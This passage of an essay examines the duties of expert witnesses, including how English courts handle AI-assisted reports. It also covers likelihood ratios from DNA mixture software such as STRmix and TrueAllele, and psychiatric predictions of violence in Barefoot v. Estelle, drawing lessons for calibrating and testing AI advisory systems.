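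These duties are owed to the court and override any obligation to whoever pays the expert. They also apply whether or not the other side objects, unlike the judge's screening under the American Rule 702. Criminal courts had no such written rules when Clark went on trial, but *The Ikarian Reefer* had been decided six years earlier. Meadow went outside his field, and Williams withheld facts that might have counted against his opinion.

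Requiring experts to state the range of opinion is an especially good protection against both overclaiming and excessive hedging. They can't pretend that everyone agrees, and they can't stop at "opinions differ" because the rules also require them to give reasons for their own position.

### Sanctions and the worry that they deter experts

An expert who breaches these duties may lose credibility with the judge, who can also refer the matter to the expert's professional body. The expert's own client can sue for negligence, because the Supreme Court ended experts' immunity from such claims in *Jones v Kaney* (2011), by five votes to two. Paul Jones, a motorcyclist injured by a drunk driver, hired the psychologist Sue Kaney, who diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder. She later signed a joint statement with the other side's expert saying that he did not have it. Jones alleged that she had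 felt pressured into signing it although it didn't reflect her view, and that he had to settle for much less money as a result.

The most serious sanction is prison for contempt of court. An expert's report must include a signed statement that its contents are true, and *Liverpool Victoria Insurance v Zafar* (2019) concerned a doctor, Asef Zafar, who had signed one recklessly. Zafar had reported that a man recovered from a minor car accident in about a week. After the man's solicitor asked for changes, Zafar revised the report to describe months of continuing pain, without examining the man again. The trial judge gave him a six-month suspended sentence. The Court of Appeal left the sentence in place but called it too lenient, and said that an expert who makes a false statement recklessly is usually almost as culpable as one who lies.

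Collins thought an immunity was justified because experts might refuse to testify if they faced such penalties. In *Jones v Kaney*, the two dissenting judges were reluctant to remove an immunity without better evidence about the consequences. The majority pointed out that barristers had lost a similar immunity a decade earlier without the harm that some had predicted. A working group on medical experts in the family courts found in 2020 that low pay and poor support, as well as fear of criticism, put doctors off the work.

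An honest and careful expert has little to fear from the legal tests themselves. A negligence claim should fail if a competent expert could have reached the same opinion, and contempt requires dishonesty or recklessness. But a doctor who wins after years of proceedings may still decide never to testify again, and colleagues who watched may decide the same.

### Experts who use AI

English courts now have to apply these duties to reports that AI helped to write. On October 29, 2026, a working group of the Civil Justice Council, an advisory body for the civil courts, published its final report on the use of AI in court documents. The group proposed requiring experts to declare when AI had generated or influenced the substance of their reports (Local Government Lawyer, *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use*, 2026). The declaration would need enough detail for the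 judge and the other side to test the evidence.

Witnesses who testify about what they saw or did would have to declare that AI had not generated or influenced the substance of their statements. The working group wanted this evidence to be in the witness's own words, according to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use" to court* (2026). Lawyers would not have to make a general declaration, because they already answer to their regulators for the documents they put their names to. *Report addresses AI use to prepare documents in UK civil proceedings* (Carolino, 2026) reports that the group also decided against requiring anyone to ask the court's permission to use AI. These proposals will not bind experts until the civil courts' rule committee adopts them.

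In a conference speech, Justice Joanna Smith, the working group's deputy chair, urged experts to start disclosing AI use immediately and warned that those who didn't could face searching questions in cross-examination (So, 2026, *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use*). The speech was advice, not a court order. She expected declarations to cover the expert's method and why AI was appropriate for the task, but to name the tool only in exceptional cases. Her main concern was that experts would hand over their judgment to an AI agent.

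In *Cornwall Council v M* (2026), an independent social worker used Microsoft Copilot to produce assessments of a parent and of relatives who might care for a child. The judge found that AI had influenced a significant part of the work and could not give the assessments much weight. At an earlier conference, Justice Waksman condemned a solicitor who had insisted on giving an expert a draft report written by AI. The Law Gazette reported that 14 percent of experts in a survey would accept work on those terms. Mosby's *Why you must verify AI-generated content in your expert report* describes another case, in which an expert on AI and misinformation cited two articles that AI had made up, and the court excluded his testimony.

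A declaration helps only if the other side can use it. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *Lawyers Left Guessing On AI Influence In Witness Statements* complain that what counts as "influencing" evidence is unclear, and that even routine research might qualify. Leaving out the name of the tool also seems a mistake, because an opponent who doesn't know which model the expert used can't look up that model's calibration record or ask it the same question.

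Judges could also become too suspicious of declared AI use. They have good reason to discount a social worker's report if the social worker didn't form an independent view of the family. But they would be wrong to discount a pediatrician's report because the pediatrician had asked an AI system to check the statistics, since any leading model today would flag the squaring of 1 in 8,543.

### Turning the duties into checks

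The English duties can be adapted for AI advisory systems because most of them describe something an evaluator can look for in an answer.

| Expert's duty | What the system's answer should do | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Stay within the field | Identify anything that needs an examination or records the system lacks | Ask questions that depend on a missing scan and count how often the system answers as if it had seen one |
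| State the range of opinion | Describe the main positions, choose one and give a reason | Use questions on which medical guidelines disagree |
| Take account of contrary facts | Mention findings that don't fit and explain why they don't change the conclusion | Put one abnormal result among 20 normal ones |
| Qualify provisional views | Name the missing information and how it could change the advice | Remove an important fact and see whether confidence falls |
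| Report a change of mind | Tell the user that the advice has changed, and why | Add an important new fact later; in other runs, just repeat the question more insistently |

Nobody can check for omitted facts by reading the answer alone. The doctors who read Williams's reports could not tell that anything was missing, and some assumed that the tests had found nothing significant. An evaluator who plants an abnormal result can detect its omission because they know what the answer should contain. If the system searches medical records by itself, a hospital can also log the records it opens and compare them with its advice.

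A system that reported every minor finding would make the important ones hard to notice. The judges in Clark's case expected a pathologist to record anything out of the ordinary, but in a report meant for other specialists. A patient might need only the unusual finding that comes closest to changing the advice, and could ask for the rest.

### One medical question worked through

Suppose a 34-year-old woman tells an AI advisory system that she has had two miscarriages in a row, both at about eight weeks. She asks whether something is wrong with her and whether she should have tests.

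An AI system could easily repeat both mistakes from Clark's case when advising a woman who has had two miscarriages. About 15 percent of recognized pregnancies end in miscarriage, and 15 percent squared is about 2 percent. The system might tell her that there is only a 2 percent chance that this was bad luck, so she can be 98 percent sure that she has an underlying condition.

To see what is wrong with this, imagine 1,000 women, each with two pregnancies. In these invented figures, 50 of them have a lasting condition that makes miscarriage more likely:

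| | Women | Risk in each pregnancy | Women with two miscarriages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting condition | 50 | 40% | 8 |
| No such condition | 950 | 14% | about 19 |

The average risk is still about 15 percent. Squaring it predicts that about 23 women will have two miscarriages, but 27 do, because the women with the condition face a higher risk both times. Eight of the 27 have the condition, so the woman's chance of having it is about 30 percent, not 98 percent.

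An answer that follows the English duties would first tell her that two miscarriages are often bad luck and that a lasting cause is possible but less likely than not. It would then explain that specialists disagree about when to test. European guidelines support testing after two losses, while the 2023 British guideline defines recurrent miscarriage as three losses but lets doctors test earlier. The system should also take a position, for example that she should ask for tests now because some causes are treatable and waiting for a third loss would be painful.

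It should also give her the main points against testing, which are that the tests often find nothing and that most women in her position have a successful next pregnancy. Its advice is provisional because it doesn't know whether a laboratory examined the tissue from either miscarriage. If both embryos had abnormal chromosomes, that would probably explain the losses and weaken the case for some of the other tests. The system can say all of this in two short paragraphs without repeating that it is not a doctor.

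Suppose she adds that she had a blood clot in her leg when she was 30. Antiphospholipid syndrome, an immune disorder, can cause both clots and miscarriages, and doctors can treat it during pregnancy. The system should tell her plainly that this changes its advice and that she should see a doctor before trying to conceive again. If she adds only that her sister is sure something is wrong, the estimate should not change.

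### Who would answer for a breach

A model can't lose a license, pay damages or go to prison, so the sanctions that enforce an expert's duties can't apply to it directly. A person or company has to be held responsible for any breach instead.

In court, the expert who signs a report can answer for it. The Civil Justice Council's group took a similar approach to lawyers, who remain responsible for their documents whatever tools they use. A doctor who relies on an AI system could answer for the treatment in the same way, but only for mistakes that a competent doctor would have noticed. Professor Berry told the Court of Appeal that defense experts depend completely on the original pathologist to supply all the relevant results. A doctor reading an AI system's summary of 400 pages of records is just as dependent on the system to include any abnormal result. If it leaves one out, it would be fairer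 to hold the developer responsible, or the hospital if it used the system without testing it for such omissions.

For a patient using the system at home, the developer is usually the only party that could be held responsible. The European Union's new product liability directive treats software as a product and lets injured people claim compensation for defects without proving negligence. It is due to apply to products sold after December 9, 2026, but it does not apply in England. Even where it applies, a patient may struggle to show that bad advice was a defect, since a good system will sometimes be wrong.

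Making developers pay for every wrong answer would raise Collins's worry again. Developers would have a strong reason to make their systems refuse medical questions or hedge every answer, much as frightened doctors avoid testifying. Patients harmed by the lack of useful advice would seldom sue, so lawsuits would do little to discourage such refusals and hedging.

Liability could instead depend on the duties in the table. For example, a developer would have to publish how often its system mentions a planted abnormal result, and would be liable for selling a version that did much worse or for hiding a known fault. Negligence law treats experts similarly, holding them liable for carelessness but not merely for being wrong. Some patients harmed by honest errors would go uncompensated, but a fund paid for by developers could cover those cases.

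The threat of punishment also matters less for correcting a system than for correcting a person. Meadow's case concerned one doctor and took almost seven years from the verdict to the final ruling. If somebody reports a fault in a model, its developer can retrain it within weeks and replace every copy. Until then, every copy gives the same bad advice, and a second opinion from the same model is likely to repeat it.

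## DNA software that states the strength of its own evidence

Forensic laboratories often must assess whether a suspect's DNA is in a sample that contains DNA from several people. Many now use software for this, most commonly STRmix and TrueAllele in the United States. Each program produces a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the DNA results are if the suspect contributed than if someone else did. This number does not establish that the suspect left the DNA, and the court combines it with the other evidence.

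### Why mixed samples are difficult

A forensic DNA profile covers about 20 places on the genome where a short sequence repeats. The number of repeats varies between people, and geneticists call each version an allele. People inherit one allele from each parent, so one person's sample normally has at most two alleles at each place. Laboratory equipment displays the alleles as peaks, which are taller when there is more DNA. Four peaks at one place suggest at least two people, but they don't show which alleles came from the same person. *DNA Mixture Interpretation* (Butler, Iyer and colleagues, 2024), a review by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compares separating the contributors' profiles to separating fingerprints left on top of one another.

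In the mid-1980s, a laboratory needed a stain about the size of a quarter for DNA testing. A few skin cells are now enough, but very small samples give erratic results. Some of a person's alleles may be missing, and stray ones may appear. The copying process also creates small false peaks that can look like a minor contributor's alleles. Analysts using older methods had to treat each allele as either present or absent, and could not properly allow for missing ones. The newer programs work with probabilities instead.

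### From peaks to a ratio

1. The analyst enters the peaks, usually leaving out any below a set height, and estimates how many people contributed.
2. The analyst chooses two rival hypotheses, for example that the sample contains the victim and the suspect, or the victim and an unknown person unrelated to the suspect.
3. The program tries many combinations of genotypes (a genotype is a person's pair of alleles at one place) and gives more weight to those that would better explain the peaks.
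4. It uses the weights, and the frequency of each genotype in the population, to work out how probable the results are under each hypothesis, then divides one probability by the other.

Suppose only two genotypes could explain the unknown person's peaks at one place, and the software gives A a weight of 0.8 and B a weight of 0.2. Suppose also that 5 percent of people have A and 10 percent have B. If the suspect has A, the top half of the ratio is 0.8. The bottom half is the average weight across everyone else who might have left the DNA, or (0.8 × 0.05) + (0.2 × 0.10) = 0.06. The ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.06, or about 13. If the suspect has B, the ratio is about 3, so the evidence still counts slightly against him even though A fits the peaks better.

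The program then multiplies the ratios from all the places. Twenty ratios of 13 would give a 23-digit number. Multiplication produced the false figure of 1 in 73 million in Sally Clark's trial, but it is reasonable here because people inherit these markers largely independently, and the programs can adjust for shared ancestry.

### What a ratio of 450 means

To turn a likelihood ratio into a probability, a juror needs to know the odds before the DNA evidence. Suppose 1,001 men could have left the DNA, and nothing else singles out the suspect. The odds that it is his are 1 to 1,000. If the ratio is 450, the calculation is:

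odds after the evidence = 1/1,000 × 450 = 0.45

probability = 0.45 ÷ (1 + 0.45) = about 31%

A juror who took "450" to mean that the DNA was 450 times more likely to be the suspect's than not would think him almost certainly the source. This is the prosecutor's fallacy again. The same ratio can nevertheless be decisive if the other evidence is stronger:

| Odds before the DNA evidence | Ratio of 4.5 | Ratio of 450 | Ratio of 495,000 |
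|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | 0.4% | 31% | 99.8% |
| 1 to 1 | 82% | 99.8% | more than 99.99% |

The scientist leaves the starting odds to the jurors, who have heard the rest of the case. Some statisticians object that the formula describes how a person updates their own beliefs using their own ratio, so jurors can't just adopt the expert's. Others reply that jurors can accept the expert's ratio, reject it or adjust it. In principle they can, but few jurors would know how to adjust a DNA ratio.

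The ratio also depends on the rival hypothesis. Butler and colleagues reproduce a textbook example in which the same results from two places on the genome give four different ratios:

| Assumption | Ratio |
|---|---|
| The victim's DNA is in the sample | 4,143 |
| No assumption about the victim | 2,895 |
| As above, with an adjustment for shared ancestry | 1,144 |
| The alternative source may be the suspect's brother | 8 |

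All four are correct answers to different questions, which is one reason the NIST reviewers conclude that there is "no single, true likelihood ratio" for a sample. None of them shows how the DNA got there. A person can pick up someone else's DNA in a handshake and leave it on an object the other person never touched.

### Two programs and one drug package

In a federal drug case in California, a laboratory found a faint mixture of two people's DNA on a package. Results from two programs, STRmix and TrueAllele, both favored the hypothesis that the defendant had *not* contributed to it. STRmix's likelihood ratio was 24, while TrueAllele's was between 1.2 million and 16.7 million, depending on the reference population.

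If the other evidence had put the odds at 10 to 1 that the DNA was the defendant's, a ratio of 24 against would leave a 29 percent chance that it was, while a ratio of 1.2 million against would leave about 1 chance in 120,000.

The criminologist William Thompson, who had advised the prosecution, compared the programs' calculations at each DNA location. In *Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA* (2023), he traced the gap to small differences in how the programs modeled the data, in their height thresholds for peaks, and in their estimates of each person's share of the DNA. He also criticized what he called an ad hoc procedure that TrueAllele used at some locations. In his view, such results rest on "a lattice of contestable assumptions."

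TrueAllele's developer, Mark Perlin, had a simpler explanation. In their reply, Perlin, Butt and Wilson (2024), in *Commentary on*, point out that TrueAllele had used 210 peaks and STRmix only 24, because the laboratory had discarded the smaller ones. They reran STRmix with different thresholds, measured in units of fluorescence:

| Minimum peak height | Peaks used | STRmix ratio against contribution |
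|---|---|---|
| 90 | 11 | 3.35 |
| 40 (original setting) | 24 | 24 |
| 20 | 38 | 30.5 million |
| 10 | 54 | 4.8 million |

The threshold alone could therefore account for a gap this large. But the figures don't fully support the letter's claim that more data gave more information, because lowering the threshold from 20 to 10 added 16 peaks yet made the ratio about six times weaker. Some of the smallest peaks may have been noise, or real signs of a different genotype.

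Cybergenetics, which makes the competing program TrueAllele and benefits if STRmix looks unstable, argues that courts should see STRmix's results across a range of thresholds. Kalafut, Curran and colleagues (2024), in *Commentary On*, another reply to Thompson, reject varying the threshold in casework. They want laboratories to set it according to which peaks are reliable data, because an analyst with several ratios has no sound way to choose among them. That is a good reason not to pick a threshold after seeing the results, but it doesn't justify keeping a court from learning that a small change in one setting would multiply the ratio by a million.

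The case never reached trial. The prosecutor dropped the more serious charge because of the DNA evidence, and the court accepted the defendant's plea in March 2023.

Such large gaps are uncommon when there is plenty of DNA. *A tale of two PG systems* (Greenspoon et al., 2024) compared 152 pairs of ratios that the two programs produced from 48 mock casework mixtures. About half the pairs differed by a factor of 100 or less, and about a quarter by at least 10,000. A large gap often makes no practical difference, since almost anyone would be persuaded by a ratio of either a trillion or a quadrillion. The programs supported different conclusions in 14 comparisons, or 9 percent, but one program supported contribution while the other opposed it in only two of these. When the researchers reran STRmix on seven of the problem mixtures with a lower threshold, its ratios for the faint contributors moved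 closer to TrueAllele's.

Human choices can have an even larger effect. In one proficiency test described by Butler and colleagues, analysts interpreted the same four-person mixture with several programs and their own hypotheses. They assumed three to five contributors and reported ratios from 100 to 10²⁸. Seven results wrongly favored exclusion. By contrast, when three laboratories ran STRmix on identical input files, more than 92 percent of the ratios agreed within a factor of ten.

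### Disputes over source code

Defendants have asked to inspect the programs' source code. In *People v. Superior Court (Chubbs)* (2015), a California appeals court refused to order disclosure of TrueAllele's code. According to *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026), the judges saw less need for the code because the defense's own declaration showed a good understanding of TrueAllele's method, and patents and articles explained it publicly. They also relied on published validation studies and expert testimony, much of it from Perlin.

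A New Jersey appeals court ordered access to TrueAllele's code in *State v. Pickett* (2021). It noted that Perlin had written six of the seven peer-reviewed studies offered as proof of reliability, and that the seventh acknowledged his involvement. New Jersey and California both used versions of the Frye test, so a difference in legal standards doesn't explain the opposite results. Most courts have ruled as California's did. Cen and colleagues counted 24 disputes over the program's code, and courts declined to compel disclosure in 21 of them.

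*Pickett* has the better argument, because a published method doesn't show that the code carries it out correctly. The defense pointed to FST, a program that New York City's laboratory had used. A federal judge had ordered disclosure of FST's code in 2016, and an audit found that the program left out some locations on the genome that carried little information. Leaving them out could exaggerate the evidence against a defendant, and the documentation didn't mention it.

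Reading code is only one way to find such faults. Researchers discovered a coding mistake in another program, EuroForMix, while comparing its results with STRmix's. Defense experts who could run a program on their own samples might learn more about its errors than they would from the code alone.

This is even more likely with an AI advisory system. A large language model's behavior depends on billions of numerical settings, which an expert can't read like ordinary code. Cen and colleagues argue that one kind of access can often replace another. For example, a patient's lawyer might not need the model's internal settings if the developer provides usage logs and enough computing power and allows unlimited test questions. The developer would also have to keep the exact version that gave the advice, since a newer model may answer differently.

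### What validation has covered

The president's science advisers concluded in 2016 that the evidence supported using these programs on mixtures of up to three people, if the minor contributor supplied at least a fifth of the DNA. They wanted more testing on harder mixtures, particularly by researchers independent of the developers.

The NIST review originally aimed to assess the reliability of mixture interpretation from public data. Butler and colleagues found 72 published studies of the programs and 20 summaries of laboratories' internal tests, but these gave too little detail for an independent assessment. Often the reviewers couldn't tell which ratio belonged to which sample or how many alleles the contributors shared. Several laboratories offered to show them the data privately, but they declined because readers would then have had to trust NIST instead of the laboratory.

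They also decided that no single statement about reliability could cover every case. They consider this kind of software the best tool available for mixtures, but its suitability for a given sample depends on how it performs in tests on known samples of similar complexity. Proficiency tests are little help, since most use simple two-person mixtures with plenty of DNA. One comparison of eight laboratories suggests that their results largely agree once a contributor supplies about 100 to 150 trillionths of a gram of DNA. Below that, some alleles go undetected and the choice of model matters more.

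### Testing whether the ratios are right

Because nobody can check a single ratio against a correct answer, researchers check thousands together. They prepare DNA mixtures from known people and run the program on contributors and non-contributors. If the program is well calibrated, ratios of about 100 should be 100 times as common among contributors as among non-contributors.

Suppose a laboratory runs 10,000 comparisons with people who contributed to a DNA sample and 10,000 with people who did not. If 300 of the contributors get a likelihood ratio near 100, about three of the non-contributors should too. If 30 do, the program should have reported ratios near 10 instead. Many validation studies check only that ratios fall as the amount of DNA falls, but a program that exaggerated every result would also pass that test.

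Very large ratios are much harder to test. To check a ratio of a billion directly, a laboratory would need more than a billion comparisons with non-contributors, although statistical shortcuts can reduce the number. *TrueAllele Casework on Virginia DNA Mixture Evidence* (Perlin, Dormer and colleagues, 2014), a study of real cases by the developer's team, reported that fewer than 0.005 percent of comparisons with non-contributors produced a ratio that favored contribution. Across millions of comparisons, no ratio was far above 1,000. This is good evidence that the program rarely produces a high ratio for a non-contributor, but it doesn't establish that a ratio reported as a trillion shouldn't have been a million.

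The log-likelihood-ratio cost, or Cllr, summarizes performance on contributors and non-contributors. Each comparison receives a penalty that is larger when the ratio points more strongly the wrong way. The penalty is log₂(1 + 1/ratio) for a contributor and log₂(1 + ratio) for a non-contributor. Cllr is the midpoint between the two groups' average penalties.

| Reported ratio | Penalty if the person contributed | Penalty if the person did not |
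|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 1.58 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 6.66 |
| 1,000,000 | almost 0 | 19.93 |

A perfect program would score 0. One that always reported a likelihood ratio of 1 would score 1, because its reports would never help anyone decide. Ratios that understate the evidence are also penalized. A program that reports 2 for a contributor when it could have supported 100 gets a much larger penalty than it would for reporting 100.

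A program can score poorly because it doesn't reliably distinguish contributors from non-contributors, or because it distinguishes them well but reports ratios that are too high or too low. To find out which, researchers use the known answers to rescale the ratios as accurately as possible, then recompute the score. Any improvement shows how much poor calibration worsened the original score. Developers could run the same test on an AI system that reports likelihood ratios, alongside the calibration tests for stated percentages.

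### How people read the ratios

Forensic bodies have tried to make ratios easier to understand by attaching words to them. The scale that an American working group of DNA analysts recommended in 2018, and the Justice Department adopted that year, runs as follows:

| Likelihood ratio | Description |
|---|---|
| 1 | Uninformative |
| 2 to just under 100 | Limited support |
| 100 to just under 10,000 | Moderate support |
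| 10,000 to just under 1 million | Strong support |
| Above 1 million | Very strong support |

The boundaries between labels are arbitrary. Ratios of 100 and 9,900 share a label, but 10,100 gets a different one. OSAC's *Human Forensic DNA Reporting Appendix Exemplar* (2025), a collection of model statements from a U.S. forensic standards organization, acknowledges that these scales are a matter of convention. A ratio of 495,000 is "strong" on the American scale but "very strong" on one from the Association of Forensic Science Providers.

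Kristy Martire, a forensic psychologist at the University of New South Wales, tested that association's labels on mock jurors. As the science writer Perkins reported from a conference talk, participants read incriminating forensic evidence and said how it changed their belief in the defendant's guilt. Those who read a ratio of 4.5 became slightly more confident of guilt, as they should have. Those who instead read the corresponding label, "weak or limited," became less confident, a mistake more than half of them made. Researchers call this the weak evidence effect. Perhaps people expect a prosecutor to present the best evidence available, so a weak item makes them doubt the whole case.

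Mock jurors found likelihood ratios of 450 and 495,000 about equally incriminating. With starting odds of 1 to 1,000, a ratio of 450 means the suspect probably did not leave the trace, while 495,000 means he almost certainly did. In a 2018 fingerprint experiment by Garrett and two colleagues, people's estimates also did not differ significantly across ratios from 10 to 100,000.

A computer's score doesn't seem to sway people much either, at least when it agrees with a human expert. Rogers and Vanderplas (2023), in *Demonstrative Evidence and the Use of Algorithms in Jury Trials*, gave 569 mock jurors a firearms examiner's testimony about a bullet. For some, the examiner also reported an algorithm's match score between 0 and 1. Sixty-two percent voted to convict when the examiner reported an identification, compared with 7 percent after an inconclusive result and 5 percent after an elimination.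 Adding the algorithm made little visible difference to these judgments, and participants did not appear to mistake its score for the probability that the defendant's gun was involved.

The experiment could easily have missed smaller effects. About 89 percent of participants rated the examiner's reliability in one of the top two categories, which left little room for the algorithm to raise the rating. The algorithm also always agreed with the examiner. An experiment in which they disagreed would show much more about how far jurors trust each.

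### Giving a doctor the strength of the evidence

An AI advisory system could also report how far a piece of evidence should move a decision. Suppose a system examines a lung scan and finds a shadow with an irregular edge. In the developer's solved cases, this finding was eight times as common in patients with cancer as in those without it. The system could report the ratio along with what it means for different patients:

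| Chance of cancer before the scan | Chance after it |
|---|---|
| 1% | 7.5% |
| 10% | 47% |
| 50% | 89% |

A doctor who knows that the patient smoked for 40 years and has been coughing blood can start from a higher row than the system would have chosen. The table should also prevent the weak evidence effect, because the reader can see that the chance has gone up. With only a ratio, the reader would have to do a calculation that many people get wrong.

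Courts have a good reason not to let the DNA analyst draw the conclusion, since the analyst usually hasn't heard the alibi or the other witnesses. But an AI system that has read the patient's full record may combine the evidence better than the doctor can, and withholding its conclusion would waste that ability. In that case it should give its own estimate, such as "about a 47 percent chance of cancer," and state the 10 percent starting point. The separate ratio is most useful when the doctor knows something important that the system doesn't.

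The system must also list the information it has already used. If the smoking history raised its starting estimate to 10 percent, a doctor who raises the estimate again for smoking will count the same evidence twice.

### Showing what changes the answer

A single ratio can depend on an unstated assumption as important as the assumption that the suspect's brother didn't leave the DNA. The user often knows whether such an assumption holds, so the system should ask. For the lung scan, it could ask whether the patient recently had pneumonia, which can leave similar shadows.

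Users can't settle technical choices such as how high a peak must be to count as DNA. The developer should make these choices in advance, using cases with known answers, and publish how much the results change with them. Giving a doctor 20 versions of every answer would be a poor substitute.

Running several models on the same case is more useful if the system reports disagreements that matter. Suppose the doctor would order a biopsy if the chance of cancer were above 5 percent, and the patient started at 1 percent. Three models give ratios of 6, 8 and 9, which raise the chance to about 6, 7 and 8 percent. All three results support a biopsy, so the doctor needs only one estimate. But if one model gives a ratio of 3, its result is about 3 percent, which is too low to justify a biopsy. The system should then show the disagreement, explain its likely cause and say which model has been more accurate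 on similar scans. Agreement is less reliable if the models learned from the same data, because they may share the same mistake.

### Questions that allow a ratio

A likelihood ratio is meaningful only if the rival answers can be stated in advance and there are enough cases with known answers to estimate how often the evidence appears when each one is true. Medical images often meet these conditions, as do suspicious card payments, because the bank usually learns whether the customer made them. As with percentages, a system should report a ratio only when it can identify the data or the tested model behind it.

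Open-ended diagnosis is harder because the right answer may not be on the list. OSAC warns that a DNA program will produce a ratio even if both hypotheses are false. A system that compares only pneumonia with cancer could strongly favor cancer in a patient who has tuberculosis. It should consider more illnesses and keep some probability for a cause not on its list, although that probability will be partly guesswork.

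A one-off forecast, such as whether a particular merger will succeed, seldom has enough comparable cases for a trustworthy ratio. The system can still give a probability, and the user can judge that probability by the system's record on other forecasts. Some decisions also depend on values. A ratio can't determine whether a patient should accept six months of harsh treatment for a 10 percent better chance of survival. The system can estimate that chance accurately, ask what matters most to the patient, and recommend a choice on that basis.

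A categorical conclusion is better than a likelihood ratio only when something rules out the alternative, as a computer-checked proof does. Kotsoglou and Biedermann (2026) criticize a new international forensic standard for allowing categorical conclusions when an examiner judges the alternative impossible. Their objection is sound because an examiner's judgment can't rule out the alternative the way such a proof can.

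## Predictions of violence and the warnings attached to risk scores

A laboratory can test DNA software on samples from known people, but it may take years to learn whether a prediction that a prisoner will be violent was right. American courts have admitted such predictions anyway. At first they relied on cross-examination to expose the weak ones. When software began producing the predictions, Wisconsin's highest court required written warnings.

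### "One hundred percent and absolute"

The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Barefoot v. Estelle* (1983). In 1978 a Texas jury convicted Thomas Barefoot of murdering a police officer. To impose a death sentence, the same jurors had to find a probability that he would commit further violent crimes and be "a continuing threat to society."

The prosecution called two psychiatrists, John Holbrook and James Grigson, who had neither examined Barefoot nor asked to. They answered a long hypothetical question that described him and his four earlier convictions, none for violence. Both diagnosed him as a sociopath. Holbrook predicted further violence "within reasonable psychiatric certainty," another variant of the customary phrase. Grigson placed Barefoot "above ten" on a ten-point scale of severity and called the chance of future violence "one hundred percent and absolute." The jurors deliberated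 for an hour and gave the answers that required a death sentence.

The American Psychiatric Association sided with Barefoot in the Supreme Court. Its best estimate was that psychiatrists were wrong in two out of three predictions of long-term violence. At the trial, Barefoot's lawyer had asked Holbrook and Grigson about studies with similar findings. Holbrook said he disagreed with them, and Grigson said that only a "small minority group" of psychiatrists accepted their conclusions and that the Association did not.

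The Court upheld the sentence by six votes to three. Justice White, writing for the majority, reasoned that because the law already let jurors predict dangerousness, it made little sense to bar psychiatrists from helping them. Doubts about the predictions affected their weight, and the defense could raise those doubts through cross-examination and its own experts. White noted that nobody had claimed psychiatrists were always wrong, "only most of the time." He thought Grigson's certainty made him easier to discredit. At a later hearing, a defense psychiatrist said that his hospital would dismiss a doctor who claimed to be 100 percent sure about a patient he hadn't examined. But the jury never heard this, because Barefoot called no expert at his trial. Texas law allowed poor defendants $500 for investigation and experts combined.

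Justice Blackmun replied in dissent that psychiatrists had no expertise in predicting violence. He argued that an ordinary person with the relevant statistics could predict it at least as well, and that psychiatrists consistently predicted too much of it. He doubted that cross-examination could expose the flaws in an intuitive judgment, since there was little in it to test. He also thought an opposing expert would not help much, because an honest one could say only that nobody can make such predictions reliably, and jurors who are legally required to make one would be tempted by the witness who offered an answer. Grigson had told a magazine that any man off the street would agree with him in most of these cases, but that jurors "feel a little better when a psychiatrist says it."

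Blackmun was less convincing when he argued that the predictions were worse than a coin flip. Suppose 10 percent of convicted murderers commit another serious assault, and a psychiatrist picks out a group in which a third of them do. Most of the psychiatrist's predictions are wrong, but members of the group are more than three times as likely as the average convicted murderer to commit another serious assault. Jurors could reasonably want to know that, provided the psychiatrist told them the chance was "about one in three." Grigson told them it was 100 percent, and nothing suggested that he could predict better than a simple table of past offenders.

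Texas executed Barefoot in 1984. The Association later expelled Grigson, but he testified in at least 57 more cases, according to *Their Futures, So Full of Dread* (Perlin, Harmon and colleagues, 2024). The paper also reports that the federal appeals court covering Texas still follows *Barefoot* and has repeatedly rejected the argument that *Daubert* replaced it. Texas's highest criminal court was more skeptical in *Coble v. State* (2010). It ruled that the trial court should have excluded a prediction based on clinical opinion, according to *Information Processing, Psychopathy, and Juror Decision Making in a Capital Murder Case* (Cox, 2014). But the judges left the death sentence in place because they saw no proof that the prediction had significantly influenced the jury.

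### How the predictions turned out

Researchers checked the prison records of 155 Texas inmates whom prosecution experts had called dangerous. None had killed again, and about 5 percent had committed an assault causing an injury that needed more than first aid. ABA Journal's *A Dangerous Assessment* described the experts as wrong 95 percent of the time on this basis.

That figure needs some care because it counts a prediction as wrong unless the prison recorded a serious assault, and the inmates were living under heavy security. One of the researchers also worked with the Texas Defender Service, which represents people facing the death penalty. The Death Penalty Information Center notes that only a fifth of the inmates had a clean record, although the other violations included having too many sheets.

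Later studies make security a less likely explanation. Cox describes research on former death row inmates whose sentences had been reduced. They committed few violent acts on death row, and few after they moved into the general prison population. In Oregon, Reidy, Sorensen and Cunningham's *Probability of Criminal Acts of Violence* followed 115 men convicted of aggravated murder for an average of 15 years. Jurors' predictions were unrelated to which men became violent in prison. When jurors rejected the claim that a man would be violent, they were right 90 percent of the time, but only because violence was rare in the whole group.

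### Clinical judgment against statistics

An expert can predict violence by clinical judgment, drawing on personal experience, or by an actuarial method, which applies a formula derived from the outcomes of many earlier offenders. Actuarial predictions are more accurate on average. If White was right to trust juries, jurors should give actuarial predictions more weight.

In *The Effects of Clinical and Scientific Expert Testimony on Juror Decision Making*, Krauss and Sales (2001) gave student mock jurors a death penalty case with either a clinical or an actuarial prediction of violence. Both types made the defendant seem more dangerous, but clinical opinion had the larger effect. The jurors rated the two as equally scientific.

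Each participant then saw one of four challenges to the expert. A lawyer attacked either the witness's credibility or the content of the testimony, or an opposing expert testified using either clinical or actuarial methods. Jurors still favored the clinical opinion, and there was little sign that any challenge worked better than the others. In a follow-up by Krauss and Lee, mock jurors deliberated for 15 minutes. The actuarial testimony had raised their estimates of dangerousness, but deliberation returned those estimates to their original level.

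Other experiments are more encouraging. When Cox had the two sides present competing experts, one clinical and one actuarial, the type of testimony made no significant difference to the sentence or to ratings of dangerousness. In *Individual versus group decision making*, exposing a weak study's flaws in cross-examination helped mock jurors tell it from a strong one, partly because it made their deliberations more productive. The paper suggests that earlier experiments may have missed this benefit because they left out deliberation. So cross-examination can work if the lawyer finds the flaw and jurors discuss it, but the mock jurors in the firearms experiments did not have both. Barefoot's lawyer asked about the right studies, but the jury had only Grigson's word on what psychiatrists thought of them.

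### The COMPAS score in State v. Loomis

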